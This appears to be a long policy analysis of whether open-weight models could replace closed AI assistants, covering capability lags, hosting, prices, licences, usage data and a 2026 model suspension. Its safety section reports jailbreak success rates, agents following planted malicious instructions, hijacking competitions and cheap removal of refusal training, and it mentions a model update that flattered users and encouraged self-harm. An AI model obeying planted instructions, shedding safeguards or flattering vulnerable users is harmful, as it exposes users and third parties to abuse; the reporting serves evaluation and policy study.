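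Epoch's average rose from three months to four, however, and the forum study found that the gap had been widening since January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. This disagreement arises partly because Cloutier and colleagues measure from the beginning of an era, when one closed model has jumped ahead, while Epoch averages over every day, including quiet periods when open models had time to catch up.

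The measured lag also depends on the choice of tests. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* (2025) used a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Eleven months after OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, no open model had matched it on those problems. Cloutier and colleagues, using mostly well-known benchmarks, found that open models matched the same advance in eight and a half months. Because so few open models are near the frontier at any time, one good or bad release can change the trend, so it seems safest to assume that the lag is roughly stable at three to ten months.

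### Converting a lag into a difference in ability

Whether four months is a small or large lag depends on how fast models improve. METR's data can be used to express the lag in terms of the work models can do. METR estimates how long a skilled person would need for each of its tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. This length is the model's time horizon.

Suppose that the time horizon of the best closed model doubles every d months, and that open models follow the same path L months later. Over L months, the closed horizon doubles L/d times, so the closed model can handle tasks that are longer by a factor of

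2^(L/d)

Mozilla estimated that open models lag closed ones by 4.4 months, and that the length of the tasks closed models can do doubles every 5.5 months. Together, these estimates imply that closed models can do tasks 1.74 times as long as open models can. If a closed model can do a task that takes a person 12 hours, the open model can do one that takes about seven. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put METR's latest doubling time at 3.6 months. With the same lag, that raises the ratio to 2.3.

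| Lag | Factor if horizons double every 5.5 months | Factor if they double every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 4.4 months | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| 8 months | 2.7 | 4.7 |
| 10 months | 3.5 | 6.9 |

When progress speeds up, the gap in ability between open and closed models can widen even if the lag in months stays the same. The best public models in METR's November report had a time horizon of up to 27 hours. A model 4.4 months behind would have a horizon of about 12 hours, and a model eight months behind about six.

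Epoch AI's index gives a rough check. When Epoch launched it, the company said that a gain of 5 points corresponded to about one doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, the 8-point gap from May would be 1.6 doublings, or a factor of three. A four-month lag gives a factor of only 2.2 at the faster doubling time, which is another hint that the lag is longer than four months.

In Mozilla's data, open models improved faster than closed ones, whereas the formula assumes that both improve at the same speed. The open models' horizons doubled every 3.9 months, and they would have caught up in about 11 months if both trends had continued. With the newer doubling time of 3.6 months for the best public models, open models would no longer be on track to catch up, although that figure comes from a partly different set of tasks.

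The hours are also unreliable as absolute figures. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons projected from benchmarks with the length of tasks that models manage in real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the projections were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. The ratio of closed to open horizons is still accurate if benchmarks exaggerate both equally, but the true ratio is larger if open developers optimise more for benchmarks.

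### The skills that an assistant needs

Most of this evidence is about programming, mathematics and hacking, so it is little help in judging how well an open model would replace a closed one for someone who wants to talk about a divorce.

Open models look strongest in ordinary conversation. Arena shows people two anonymous answers to the same prompt and asks which they prefer. In July 2026, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* reported that Kimi K3 placed above Claude Opus 4.8 in Arena's overall text ranking. Opus 4.8 was only seven weeks older and had been Anthropic's flagship until June. But Mozilla reports that Kimi K3's developer, Moonshot, concedes the model still trails in conversational polish. Both could be true, because a vote on one answer doesn't test whether an assistant is pleasant or consistent over a long conversation.

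In long conversations, a model also has to use a lot of earlier text. Mozilla cites a test in which models had to find several facts hidden in a text of a million tokens (roughly, word fragments), several times the length of a long novel. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro found 89% of them and DeepSeek V4 Pro found 41%, even though it was two months newer. This difference might matter a lot to someone who wants an assistant to remember a year of their life, but hardly at all for short requests such as asking for a recipe.

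In professional work, closed models have a moderate lead. On a benchmark of tasks such as writing reports, Fable 5 was 92 Elo points ahead of Kimi K3, the largest such difference among the benchmarks that Mozilla compared. Under the usual Elo formula, a 92-point lead means winning about 63% of comparisons. Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 on Cloutier and colleagues' own benchmarks, but they still preferred Fable 5 for daily work, partly because Anthropic had built better software around it.

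None of these estimates measures how well an AI can model people, the ability a restriction agreement is supposed to limit. According to Artificial Analysis, the Intelligence Index that scaling01 used combined nine tests covering professional work, programming, science, factual knowledge, long documents and customer service at a bank. Only the banking test is mainly about dealing with a person, and it checks whether the model handles a request correctly. Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* describes a newer version of the index as covering knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. CAISI's tests are entirely technical, and AISI warns against generalizing from its cybersecurity results.

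Arena's votes come closest to measuring how well a model understands its users, because winning votes requires predicting what people will like. But a model could also win votes just by having learned that people like confident answers and tidy formatting.

Open models may lag only a little in modelling people, because ordinary human writing contains a great deal about how people think, and open developers can train on it as easily as anyone. But the lag could be long, because closed developers also have records of how an enormous number of users reacted to their assistants, and an open developer can't download those. Psychologists have tests of whether someone can track another person's false beliefs. Versions of these tests exist for language models, and a researcher could compute a lag from them in the same way as for programming. A better test would have models predict what particular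 people will say or decide, then compare the predictions with what those people did.

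## What it takes to run a downloaded model, and what the user gets

Most of those lags are for the largest open models, which hardly anyone could run at home. Anyone can download the weights, but turning them into something like ChatGPT takes hardware, software and patience. How much of each depends mostly on the model's size.

### From a file to an assistant

The weights have to fit in memory, preferably on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing. They take up

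memory in GB = parameters in billions × bits per parameter / 8

Developers often store each parameter in 16 bits. Rounding it to 8 or 4 bits saves memory and usually reduces accuracy a little. A model with 27 billion parameters needs 54 GB at 16 bits but only about 14 GB at 4 bits, which fits on an expensive gaming card. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so it would need 1.4 TB at 4 bits. *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026) gives the actual download size as 1.56 TB, presumably because Moonshot left some parts at higher precision. Just holding the model in memory would take 49 gaming cards with 32 GB each.

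Kimi K3 uses only part of this at a time. For each token, it uses 16 of its 896 sub-networks, called experts, according to vLLM's *Kimi K3*, a guide to running the model. This makes the model faster but no smaller, because the next token may need different experts.

The model also needs working memory, which grows with the length of the conversation. In July 2026, a user on the Hugging Face page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* described running the model on 16 Nvidia H200 chips with 141 GB of memory each. The weights took up 103 GB of every chip. About 8 GB was left for conversations, enough for about 309,000 tokens across all users, although Kimi K3 can in principle handle a million tokens in a single conversation. Official advice is to use more chips. Nvidia's *Kimi-K3* lists a setup with 32 H200s for one copy of the model, and the hosting company Northflank reports that Moonshot recommends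 at least 64 chips.

The user then needs a serving program, which loads the weights, splits them across the chips and handles requests. Several are free, including vLLM, which could run Kimi K3 from the day Moonshot released the weights, according to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026). But when the user on Hugging Face tried it, a fault put about 130 GB of weights on each chip instead of the expected 98 GB, which left too little memory for conversations. Another serving program worked after two fixes and took 13 minutes to start. For a small model on one gaming card, free desktop programs do nearly all of this in a few clicks.

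The running model still needs other software to work as an assistant. The server takes in text and returns text, so somebody has to supply a chat program. The model retains nothing between messages, so this program must resend the whole conversation each time, which for Kimi K3 includes the reasoning behind its earlier answers. For web search, the program must pass the model's queries to a search service and return the results to the model. To carry information from one conversation to the next, it must save notes and add them to later conversations. Free programs can do these things, but they start without the history that a closed assistant has built up.

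James Landay, quoted in Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026), argues that this history makes a closed service harder to leave the longer someone uses it. Under a restriction agreement, the history would discourage users from switching to an open model much less, because they would lose the closed service either way.

Someone also has to install updates and replace the model when a better one comes out. In return, the user's conversations can stay on their own machine, and, as AISI points out, no provider can change or retire the model. That could matter a lot to someone who has grown attached to a particular assistant.

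### A hosted floor and a local floor

People who can't run Kimi K3 can still use it through hosted inference, where a company runs the model on its own servers and sells access. So there are two floors. The hosted floor is the best open model that some company will serve, and the local floor is the best one that fits on a person's own computer.

According to Mozilla, the best open model was three points behind the best closed one on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index in September 2026. The best model that runs on one server was 10 points behind the best closed model, and the best that runs on one GPU was 23 points behind. The gap could be wider on a home computer, since data-centre GPUs have more memory than gaming cards.

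Epoch AI's latest estimate, from August 2025, is that a model running on one top gaming card, which then cost just under $2,500, could match the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. One of the strongest small models in Epoch's data is a July 2025 version of Alibaba's Qwen3 with about 30 billion parameters. By the usual definition of lag, it was six months behind closed models on Artificial Analysis' index and nearly eight months behind in Arena's votes, which are closer to ordinary conversation.

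The lag may not have changed much since. In April 2026, according to HyperAI Super Neural's *Open-Source Small LLMs Reach GPT‑5‑Level Intelligence*, Artificial Analysis gave the 27-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 the same score as GPT-5, which was then eight months old. However, GPT-5 was tested at its medium setting, not its best one.

These figures may overstate the abilities of small models, because Epoch thinks their developers are more likely to optimise for particular benchmarks. In *The Desktop Frontier*, a talk in favour of local AI, Osman (2026) forecast that a model running on one gaming card would match GLM-5.2 in about 18 months. CAISI rated GLM-5.2 about level with GPT-5.2, from December 2025, so the forecast implies that local models lag the leading ones by around two years. A lag of a year or somewhat more seems a reasonable guess for people who own such a card. Most people don't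 own one, and the models that fit on an ordinary laptop or phone are smaller still.

For most users who lose a closed assistant, then, open models run by hosting companies matter more than models they could run themselves. Hosts can also appear quickly. Seven were selling Kimi K3 through OpenRouter when Willison wrote about the release. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* explains that an open release suits a developer short of computing power because other companies can run the model on their own servers.

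### Prices

Most of those seven hosts charged the same as Moonshot, $3 per million tokens that the model reads and $15 per million that it writes. Suppose someone sends 20 messages a day, and for each one the model reads 3,000 tokens of earlier conversation and writes 1,000, including its reasoning. Each message costs 2.4 cents, and a month costs about $14. A $2,500 gaming card, which couldn't run Kimi K3, costs as much as more than 14 years of this use.

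Hosting is cheap partly because many users can share the same chips. In the test on 16 H200s, the model generated 17 tokens a second when handling one request and 147 a second in total when handling 54 at once, almost nine times as many. A private owner would leave most of that capacity idle.

Open models can be far cheaper than closed ones that do the same work. AISI compared costs on cybersecurity tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, using the developers' advertised prices. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, compared with 28 cents for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The second difference has probably shrunk, because DeepSeek raised its prices for output tokens by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6 that August, according to Mozilla. Even if the whole bill rose by a factor of 4.6, a task would cost $1.29, about a tenth of the price of Opus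 4.5.

A closed model can cost less to use than an open one. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from September 2025, found that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model at a similar level of performance. An agreement would remove those cheaper closed models too, but paying $14 a month for an open model seems unlikely to deter many people who had paid for an assistant.

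### What the licences allow

Licences restrict hosts more than they restrict individuals. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists the terms of the main open models. DeepSeek's models, GLM-5.2, Qwen, gpt-oss and Gemma 4 have permissive licences, which let anyone use, modify and sell the models.

Kimi K3's licence is stricter. A company that sells access to models and has total revenue above $20 million over 12 months must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using Kimi K3 commercially. Interconnected calls this threshold "comically low", because almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it. Meta's Muse Spark Open has a similar $20 million threshold for hosts, and Z.ai requires a security review before the largest companies can use GLM-5.3.

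Moonshot therefore has some control over the hosted floor but almost none over the local one. If it joined a restriction agreement, it could refuse to license new hosts. The best permissively licensed model would then set the legal hosted floor, and it would still be a good model. *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*, from the Open Source Initiative, reports that half of the ten most-used models in Mozilla's data have licences the Initiative has approved.

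Some hosts might also ignore the terms. Lambert notes that many of the terms are untested in court, and that requirements to display the model's name have mostly not been followed.

### Why fewer open models reach production

Businesses have more trouble with open models than you would expect from the prices. In May 2026, SlashData and Mozilla surveyed 1,494 developers who were adding AI to their applications. According to SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%*, 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones. But only 51% of those using open models ran them in production, meaning in a product that customers use, compared with 63% of those using closed models.

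SlashData blames the work of running the models. In the full results Mozilla published, 27% of developers named infrastructure or computing costs as a challenge, 26% security, privacy or compliance, 24% maintenance, and 23% deployment and scaling. Only 17% said the models weren't good enough. Closed services also tend to come with the security and medical-privacy paperwork that many companies need.

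Money alone doesn't seem to solve this. Among professional developers, the production rate for closed models was 54% at small businesses and 73% at large enterprises, while the rate for open models was 53% and 57%. SlashData concludes that companies can't fix the problem individually by spending more, and that the tools need to improve.

The survey may understate how much quality matters. Developers who thought open models were too weak for their product might never have started using one, and so wouldn't have complained. Half of the respondents used both open and closed models, and some of them may keep a closed model in production while they experiment with an open one. If closed models disappeared, those developers would have a much stronger reason to switch fully. The survey is better evidence that businesses would find switching slow and annoying than that they would refuse to switch.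 A company that rents an open model from a host also avoids much of the work.

### How safe the substitute is

The developer of a closed model can filter its inputs and outputs, watch for misuse and ban users. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) explain that none of this is reliable once the weights are public. Anyone running the model can switch off external filters, and no provider sees what they do with it. Undoing the model's training to refuse requests is also quick and cheap, according to UK AISI. Casper and colleagues report that people have already made thousands of open text models with their safeguards disabled.

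This loss of control also matters when the developer makes a mistake. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users too much and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to an earlier version, which it couldn't have done for downloaded copies of gpt-oss-120b. Casper and colleagues note that gpt-oss-120b had over three million downloads a month. This is perhaps the most relevant difference for an assistant that people confide in.

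Official tests have mostly covered crime, weapons and attacks on AI agents. In September 2025, NIST reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, a trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as leading American ones to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. However, the American models included OpenAI's gpt-oss, which also has open weights, so the results may reflect DeepSeek's training more than its open weights.

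Newer open models have done better on some of these tests. In July 2026, CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks on GLM-5.2, and none worked. Attacks that CAISI developed for each model took longer to succeed against GLM-5.2 than against other open models, but not as long as against closed American ones. GLM-5.2 also refused most openly malicious questions about hacking, even with a jailbreak.

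But it never refused to help when CAISI gave it 10 tasks that involved developing attacks on software, and it answered sensitive biology questions much more often than American models did. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, the nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of its hacking or biology tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test.

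All of these results are for models with their original training intact. Modifying the weights can leave a model with much weaker guardrails. CTC Sentinel (2026) describes a counter-terrorism benchmark on which the major models generally did poorly and modified open models had almost no guardrails.

Attackers can bypass the safeguards on closed models too. An update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that skilled attackers could get past safeguards about half the time when they had 10 attempts. In a public competition that CAISI helped to analyse, over 400 people made more than 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models, and at least one attempt succeeded against every model. Missing safeguards also matter less for tasks where the model is little help. MLex's *UK testing finds text-based AI models offer little help for fraud, cybercrime* (2026) reports that AISI tested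 14 text models and found they gave little practical help with fraud, although "uncensored" open models posed more risk than closed models with safeguards.

None of these comparisons measured how an assistant treats lonely or suicidal users, or whether it encourages people to depend on it. An open model could be worse than ChatGPT at refusing hacking requests but no worse in how it treats vulnerable users or encourages dependence, or the reverse.

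### Whether restraint would leave users less protected

One might worry that a restriction agreement would do harm by moving people from guarded assistants to unguarded ones. Suppose that an hour with an open assistant causes r times as much harm as an hour with a closed one, and that leakage is ℓ. Total harm after the agreement is then ℓr times what it was before, so the agreement reduces harm only if

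r < 1/ℓ

If a quarter of use moves to open models, those models would have to be more than four times as harmful per hour for the agreement to backfire. If 61% moves, as in one of the earlier examples, 1.6 times is enough. If all of it moves, any increase in harm per hour is enough. The calculation leaves out any benefit from delaying more capable assistants.

A supporter of the agreement can reply that r depends on who moves. People who want an assistant without safeguards can download one today, so the agreement changes little for them. The people who would move because of it are mostly ordinary users, who would probably sign up for a hosted service and leave the settings alone. The host controls access as a closed developer does, so it can filter and monitor traffic and ban users. In an audit of Kimi K3, Anzen Research found that some refusal results reflected the provider's filters as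 well as the model.

This seems right for most people, but it shows only that hosts can protect users. Companies selling the same model at the same price have little to compete on, and a stricter filter costs money and annoys some customers. If one host bans somebody, another may accept them. If a model turns out to encourage self-harm, each host has to notice and replace it separately. A large cloud company with a reputation to lose would probably protect users about as well as OpenAI. A small host that sells mainly to programmers might leave that to whoever builds the chat app.

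## How much of today's use open models could serve

Easy access to an open model helps people only if the model can do what they now use ChatGPT or Claude for. The best open models can probably handle most everyday requests. The exceptions are mostly long technical and professional jobs, which make up few of the messages but bring in much of the revenue.

### What people ask for

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to classify about 1.1 million messages sent between May 2024 and June 2025. No researcher read the messages. By June 2025, 73% of messages were unrelated to paid work.

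| Topic | Share of messages, mid-2025 | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | 29% | Tutoring, how-to advice, ideas, fitness plans |
| Writing | 24% | Editing, emails, translation, summaries |
| Seeking information | 24% | Facts, products, recipes |
| Multimedia | 7% | Making or analysing images |
| Technical help | 5% | Programming, calculations, data analysis |
| Everything else | about 11% | Chat, role-play, personal matters, unclear requests |

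About two thirds of the writing requests asked ChatGPT to change text the user had supplied. Over the whole year, tutoring accounted for 10.2% of messages and programming for only 4.2%. By contrast, programming made up a third of work-related conversations with Claude in an Anthropic study that Chatterji and colleagues cite.

Relationships and personal reflection came to 1.9%, and games and role-play to 0.4%. An earlier ranking put therapy and companionship first, but it drew on Reddit posts and similar sources, which probably overrepresent unusual uses. Counting topics can still hide personal conversations, though. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a later study of 202,590 conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, notes that people mix personal disclosures with requests for information and help in the same exchange. A message asking for help with a letter to an estranged brother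 counts as writing, although a good answer depends on understanding both brothers.

The mix also depends on whose conversations a study uses. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) used WildChat, a public collection of conversations that users agreed to share. Self-expression, which covers chat, role-play and personal matters, made up 17% of the Australian conversations, compared with 7.5% in OpenAI's worldwide data.

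Newer figures from OpenAI are broadly similar. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that multimedia had reached 7.8% of messages by the second quarter of 2026, still behind guidance, writing and information. All of OpenAI's figures leave out company accounts. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), updated in October, also leaves out the programming agent Codex, and OpenAI warns that the dataset probably underrepresents business and technical use.

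### Uses that stay equally hard

Suppose that every use has a threshold, a level of ability above which the user hardly notices further improvement. For a task like writing a cover letter, which is about as hard now as it was in 2023, the threshold stays where it is. Open models cross it some months after closed ones do and can serve that use from then on. But if the user gives each new model a harder job, the threshold rises along with the frontier, and open models may never quite catch up with it.

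Most drafting, everyday advice, school tutoring and casual conversation seem to require a fairly fixed level of capability, which open models have probably reached. In July 2025, 700 million people were sending ChatGPT 18 billion messages a week. GPT-5 came out the following month, and CAISI has since rated the open model DeepSeek V4 Pro about level with it. So, at least on technical benchmarks, the best open models are now as good as the models those 700 million people evidently found worth using.

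Developers' choices also suggest that many uses don't need the best model. Demirer and colleagues found that the models OpenRouter's customers used in late 2025 had an average intelligence score of 0.51 for programming, 0.37 for trivia and 0.32 for translation, while the best available model scored above 0.7. Customers also used models well below the frontier for role-play.

Role-play, the category in OpenRouter's data closest to companionship, accounted for about 15% of its tokens, compared with 0.4% of ChatGPT messages. Tokens and messages aren't directly comparable, but companion apps may also buy access to models through services like OpenRouter, and ChatGPT's data would then miss much of this use. Developers building for role-play mostly didn't use the newest models.

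The level of capability people need from an assistant can rise even when it looks fixed. Chatterji and colleagues found that even ChatGPT's earliest users were sending more messages in 2025 than ever before, and attributed the increase to better models and to people gradually finding new uses. Someone who once wanted a cover letter might now want an assistant to run the whole job search. A person with a serious illness would presumably want the best medical advice available, even if last year's was good.

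### Uses that keep getting harder

Programming is the clearest case of a rising threshold. It made up nearly half of use on OpenRouter in late 2025. Demirer and colleagues found that programmers there switched to Claude 3.7, 4 and 4.5 immediately after each release, while trivia and marketing users were slower to adopt new versions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose.

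A lag matters more to these users. An open model eight months behind can handle jobs only about a fifth as long as the best closed model can, so a programmer who delegates day-long jobs will notice the difference. The difference might be larger than the benchmarks indicate. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* argues that closed models are improving most at long, specialised tasks in fields like law and healthcare, and that public benchmarks miss many of these gains.

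Open models have become commercially useful. Cloutier and colleagues say that nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for anything economically valuable, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that took Anthropic's annualised revenue past $65 billion.

If closed models disappeared, a weaker open model would still be better than none. A programmer using a model six months behind could no longer delegate the newest and longest tasks, but could still delegate most of what they delegated in the spring.

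Many of these programmers might not need the substitute. A restriction agreement would let closed developers keep selling restricted systems for engineering, and those systems could do some of the programming if they understood instructions well enough. The agreement would mainly remove closed models from advice, tutoring and conversation, which open models can most easily serve. The objection from open-weight models is therefore stronger than it would look from a figure for all AI use.

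### Tokens, spending and the OpenRouter rankings

People on OpenRouter can easily choose between models, and they now often choose open ones, as one would expect if open models are good enough for so much. Mozilla reports that eight of the ten models that processed the most tokens there in August 2026 were open-weight, seven of them Chinese. That month DeepSeek also took first place by number of requests, which Google had held for 51 weeks. *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, an undated post by the investor Tunguz, puts open models at 69% of the tokens that OpenRouter's data attributes to a named open or closed model.

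Open models' share was much lower in 2025. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, found that it averaged 21% from May to September. Demirer and colleagues give conflicting figures. They say it stayed below 30%, but their more detailed account has it rising to 45% in August and falling to 25% in December. By either account, the share has grown a great deal since, without anyone withdrawing a closed product.

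OpenRouter's customers are not much like the public, though. They are mostly developers, often at young companies, and they chose a service whose main attraction is easy switching between models. Companies that have settled on OpenAI or Anthropic can buy from them directly. Nagle and Yue estimate that OpenRouter handles just under 1% of the market for paid access to models, excluding subscriptions to chatbots like ChatGPT. They acknowledge that OpenRouter's data leaves out open models that people run on their own hardware, but think that on balance it overstates how much people use open models.

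Tokens are a poor measure of use as well. A programming agent that keeps rereading a large codebase can use more tokens in an hour than someone chatting uses in a week. Cheap models also attract the jobs that need the most tokens, because the price per token matters most for those jobs.

Spending gives more weight to the work that people will pay for. If open models process a share s of all tokens and cost r times as much per token as closed ones, their share of spending is

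sr / (sr + 1 − s)

In Nagle and Yue's data, open models accounted for 21% of usage and their price was about 16% that of closed models. Together these figures imply that open models received 4% of spending, in line with what Nagle and Yue observed. In one week of September 2025, closed models from the ten largest developers took in $4.2 million through OpenRouter, and open ones took in $142,000.

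With Tunguz's token share of 69% and the same price ratio, open models would receive 26% of spending. But the price ratio has probably risen. Mozilla lists an open model that scored two points below Fable 5 and cost 30% as much, and at that ratio open models would receive 40% of spending. So closed models may still receive most of the money even on a platform where open models process most of the tokens.

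Some evidence suggests that open models are heavily used outside OpenRouter too. Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks, a company that hosts open models, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice what OpenAI's paid interface for developers processed at the end of March. The comparison overstates Fireworks's volume relative to OpenAI's, because the Fireworks figure is from months later and the OpenAI figure leaves out ChatGPT.

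### Why customers paid more for closed models

Nagle and Yue found that people used open models surprisingly little in 2025, given the models' quality and price. The open models on OpenRouter scored about 90% as high as the closed ones on a test of graduate-level science, and cost about a sixth as much. Some were both better and cheaper than closed models. For example, Alibaba's Qwen 235B beat GPT-4.1 on science and programming at about a tenth of the price, yet GPT-4.1 got orders of magnitude more use. Across the platform, open models got 63–88% less use than closed ones with similar prices and scores. This is only a correlation, since closed models could have had other advantages.

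They then simulated customers replacing each closed model with a cheaper, higher-scoring open one wherever one existed. Depending on the test and the method of choosing replacements, customers would have saved 57–80% of their total spending on OpenRouter. Nobody can save more on a product than they spend on it, so at least 57% of spending must have gone to closed models that had a cheaper, higher-scoring open alternative. If the scores are right, a lack of capable open models does not explain most of that spending.

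Nagle and Yue list possible explanations but can't tell which matter most. Some would no longer apply if closed assistants disappeared. A customer who hasn't noticed that better models exist, sticks with a famous brand, or doesn't want to rewrite prompts that work would have to look for another model once the old one stopped working.

Other reasons would remain. A company may want a supplier it can sue, or may distrust Chinese models and small hosts. Nagle and Yue also met organisations that wrongly believed an open model would expose their data to competitors. Most importantly, the benchmarks may miss qualities such as reliability or style. If closed models were much better in those respects, customers had a reason to pay more, and fewer would be satisfied with an open model.

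Customers don't seem very sensitive to price, even when quality is identical. Demirer and colleagues compared companies that host the same open model and found that a host whose price was 1% lower processed about 1.1% more tokens. That seems a small response for identical products, and some of it may come from OpenRouter's software, which can choose a host automatically and takes price into account. A 10% longer wait for the first word was associated with about 1% less use.

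Habit probably explains some of this. In data from Microsoft's cloud service, Demirer and colleagues found that more than half of companies used a single model in any given month, and that most of the others did over 90% of their work with one model. These companies could probably use an open model, but many have never seriously tried one.

### Companies that have already switched

Two committees of the US House of Representatives have been investigating American companies that switched to open models, because many of those models are Chinese. In an April 2026 letter to Airbnb, published in the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026), the chairmen noted that Airbnb had said it relied on Alibaba's Qwen because it was "fast and cheap". In a July letter to the delivery company DoorDash, quoted in the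 Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation into Security Risks* (2026), they accepted that companies may choose such models for their abilities, lower cost and the freedom to customise them, and to avoid depending on a few closed developers.

DoorDash still uses closed models, though. Quartz (2026) reports that the company uses Kimi K2.6 for lower-level AI work, and that its research lab rated both Kimi K2.6 and the closed Fable 5 above the Anthropic models it had used before. One would expect roughly this division if only some of a company's work has a fixed threshold.

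The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) describes findings that US House chairmen published on 20 November. The chairmen found that startups and large companies alike were adopting Chinese open-weight models because the models were cheap, worked well and were easy to customise. They warned that removing the models later would take years, which suggests that companies are using them for more than experiments. But the chairmen were making a case about security and picked prominent examples, so their report can't show how common such use is. In SlashData's survey, 29% of developers used only open models.

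The chairmen also want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. If Congress agreed, affected companies would have to use American open models, which lag further behind.

### A billion people who never compared models

The discussion above covers only developers and businesses. OpenAI says that more than a billion people use ChatGPT, and most of them have probably never thought about whether a model has open weights. Other people use AI without seeking it out, when they read the summaries that search engines and messaging apps now display.

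Few ChatGPT users have tried an open model, so ChatGPT's popularity doesn't show that they would find one inadequate. It does show how much people's choice of tool depends on what they encounter first. If a search engine replaced the closed model behind its summaries with an open one, its users would switch to the open model without doing anything. Many of them would go back to clicking on links if it removed the summaries. Chatterji and colleagues describe information-seeking on ChatGPT as a very close substitute for web search, so people might return to ordinary search for some of the quarter of messages that seek information, even though an open model could answer them.

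Judged on ability alone, open models could probably serve 60–90% of the messages that people now send to consumer assistants. The upper figure excludes image work, which may need a separate model, and the hardest technical requests. The lower figure is based on the 77% of messages that are about guidance, writing and information. Subtracting a fifth of these, for requests that need something open models still do noticeably worse, such as keeping track of a very long conversation, leaves 62%. The fifth is a guess, because nobody seems to have given a large sample of ordinary users' requests to both open and closed models and asked the users whether they minded the difference.

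For business use, it seems reasonable to estimate that open models could replace about half of current spending on closed models. This is slightly below the 57% in Nagle and Yue's simulation because benchmarks tend to overstate how well open models perform. The estimate is less reliable than the consumer range because the simulation uses data from one unusual platform in the summer of 2025, and both open and closed models have improved a great deal since.

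## What users did when a closed product was withdrawn

People might not switch to an open model even if it could do their work. The best way to find out who would switch is to withdraw all closed models, which nobody has done. But governments and companies have occasionally withdrawn a single product, sometimes with almost no warning, and a few researchers have studied what its users did next.

### Nineteen days without Claude Fable 5

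Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government ordered the company at 5:21 pm Eastern time that Friday to cut off access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country. The government had learned of a way around the model's safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled the model for everyone. Willison (2026), in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, describes running a script that greeted the model about once a minute. At 9:59 pm the script received an error message recommending Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's previous flagship.

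The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It had a stricter filter, which passed suspicious requests to Opus 4.8 and flagged more harmless programming work than before. At first, subscribers could use only half of their weekly allowance on it. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that users complained about both the filter and the limit.

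The withdrawal has some strengths as an experiment. The order came from outside, had nothing to do with how much people liked the model, and affected every customer on the same evening. But it removed only one product from a crowded market, and Anthropic's older models, ChatGPT and Gemini kept working.

Fable 5 had been out for only three days when it was suspended, so few people could have come to depend on it. Forrester's *Total Recall* notes that most companies hadn't yet built it into their products, and concludes that the suspension probably did them little harm. Even a month after launch, Fable 5 accounted for only 6% of Anthropic tokens and 11% of Anthropic spending in data from the corporate-card company Ramp, which Tunguz (2026) cites in *Honestly, Who Buys SOTA?*

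An attractive open alternative appeared within days. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, gave GLM-5.2 to its coding plan subscribers on 13 June, the day after the suspension, and published the weights on the 16th. Willison (2026), in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*, found nine companies offering it through OpenRouter the next day. Most charged $1.40 per million tokens read and $4.40 per million written, compared with $5 and $25 for Opus 4.8. GLM-5.2 also ranked second on a leaderboard for web development, behind Fable 5.

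Shen (2026), in *Anthropic's AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine*, quotes an analyst who took a rally in Zhipu's shares as proof that the market had understood the opportunity the blackout created. But a share price reflects what investors expect customers to do, and investors would probably have welcomed a strong new model in any week.

### Who gained on OpenRouter

*Quantitative Analysis*, a blog post about the suspension, totals the tokens that OpenRouter's customers sent to 446 models and groups them by developer. The last column of the table combines DeepSeek, Xiaomi, MiniMax and Tencent.

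| Week in June 2026 | All tokens | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Z.ai | Four other Chinese companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8 | 24 trillion | 19.1% | 3.4% | 10.5% | 0% | 66.8% |
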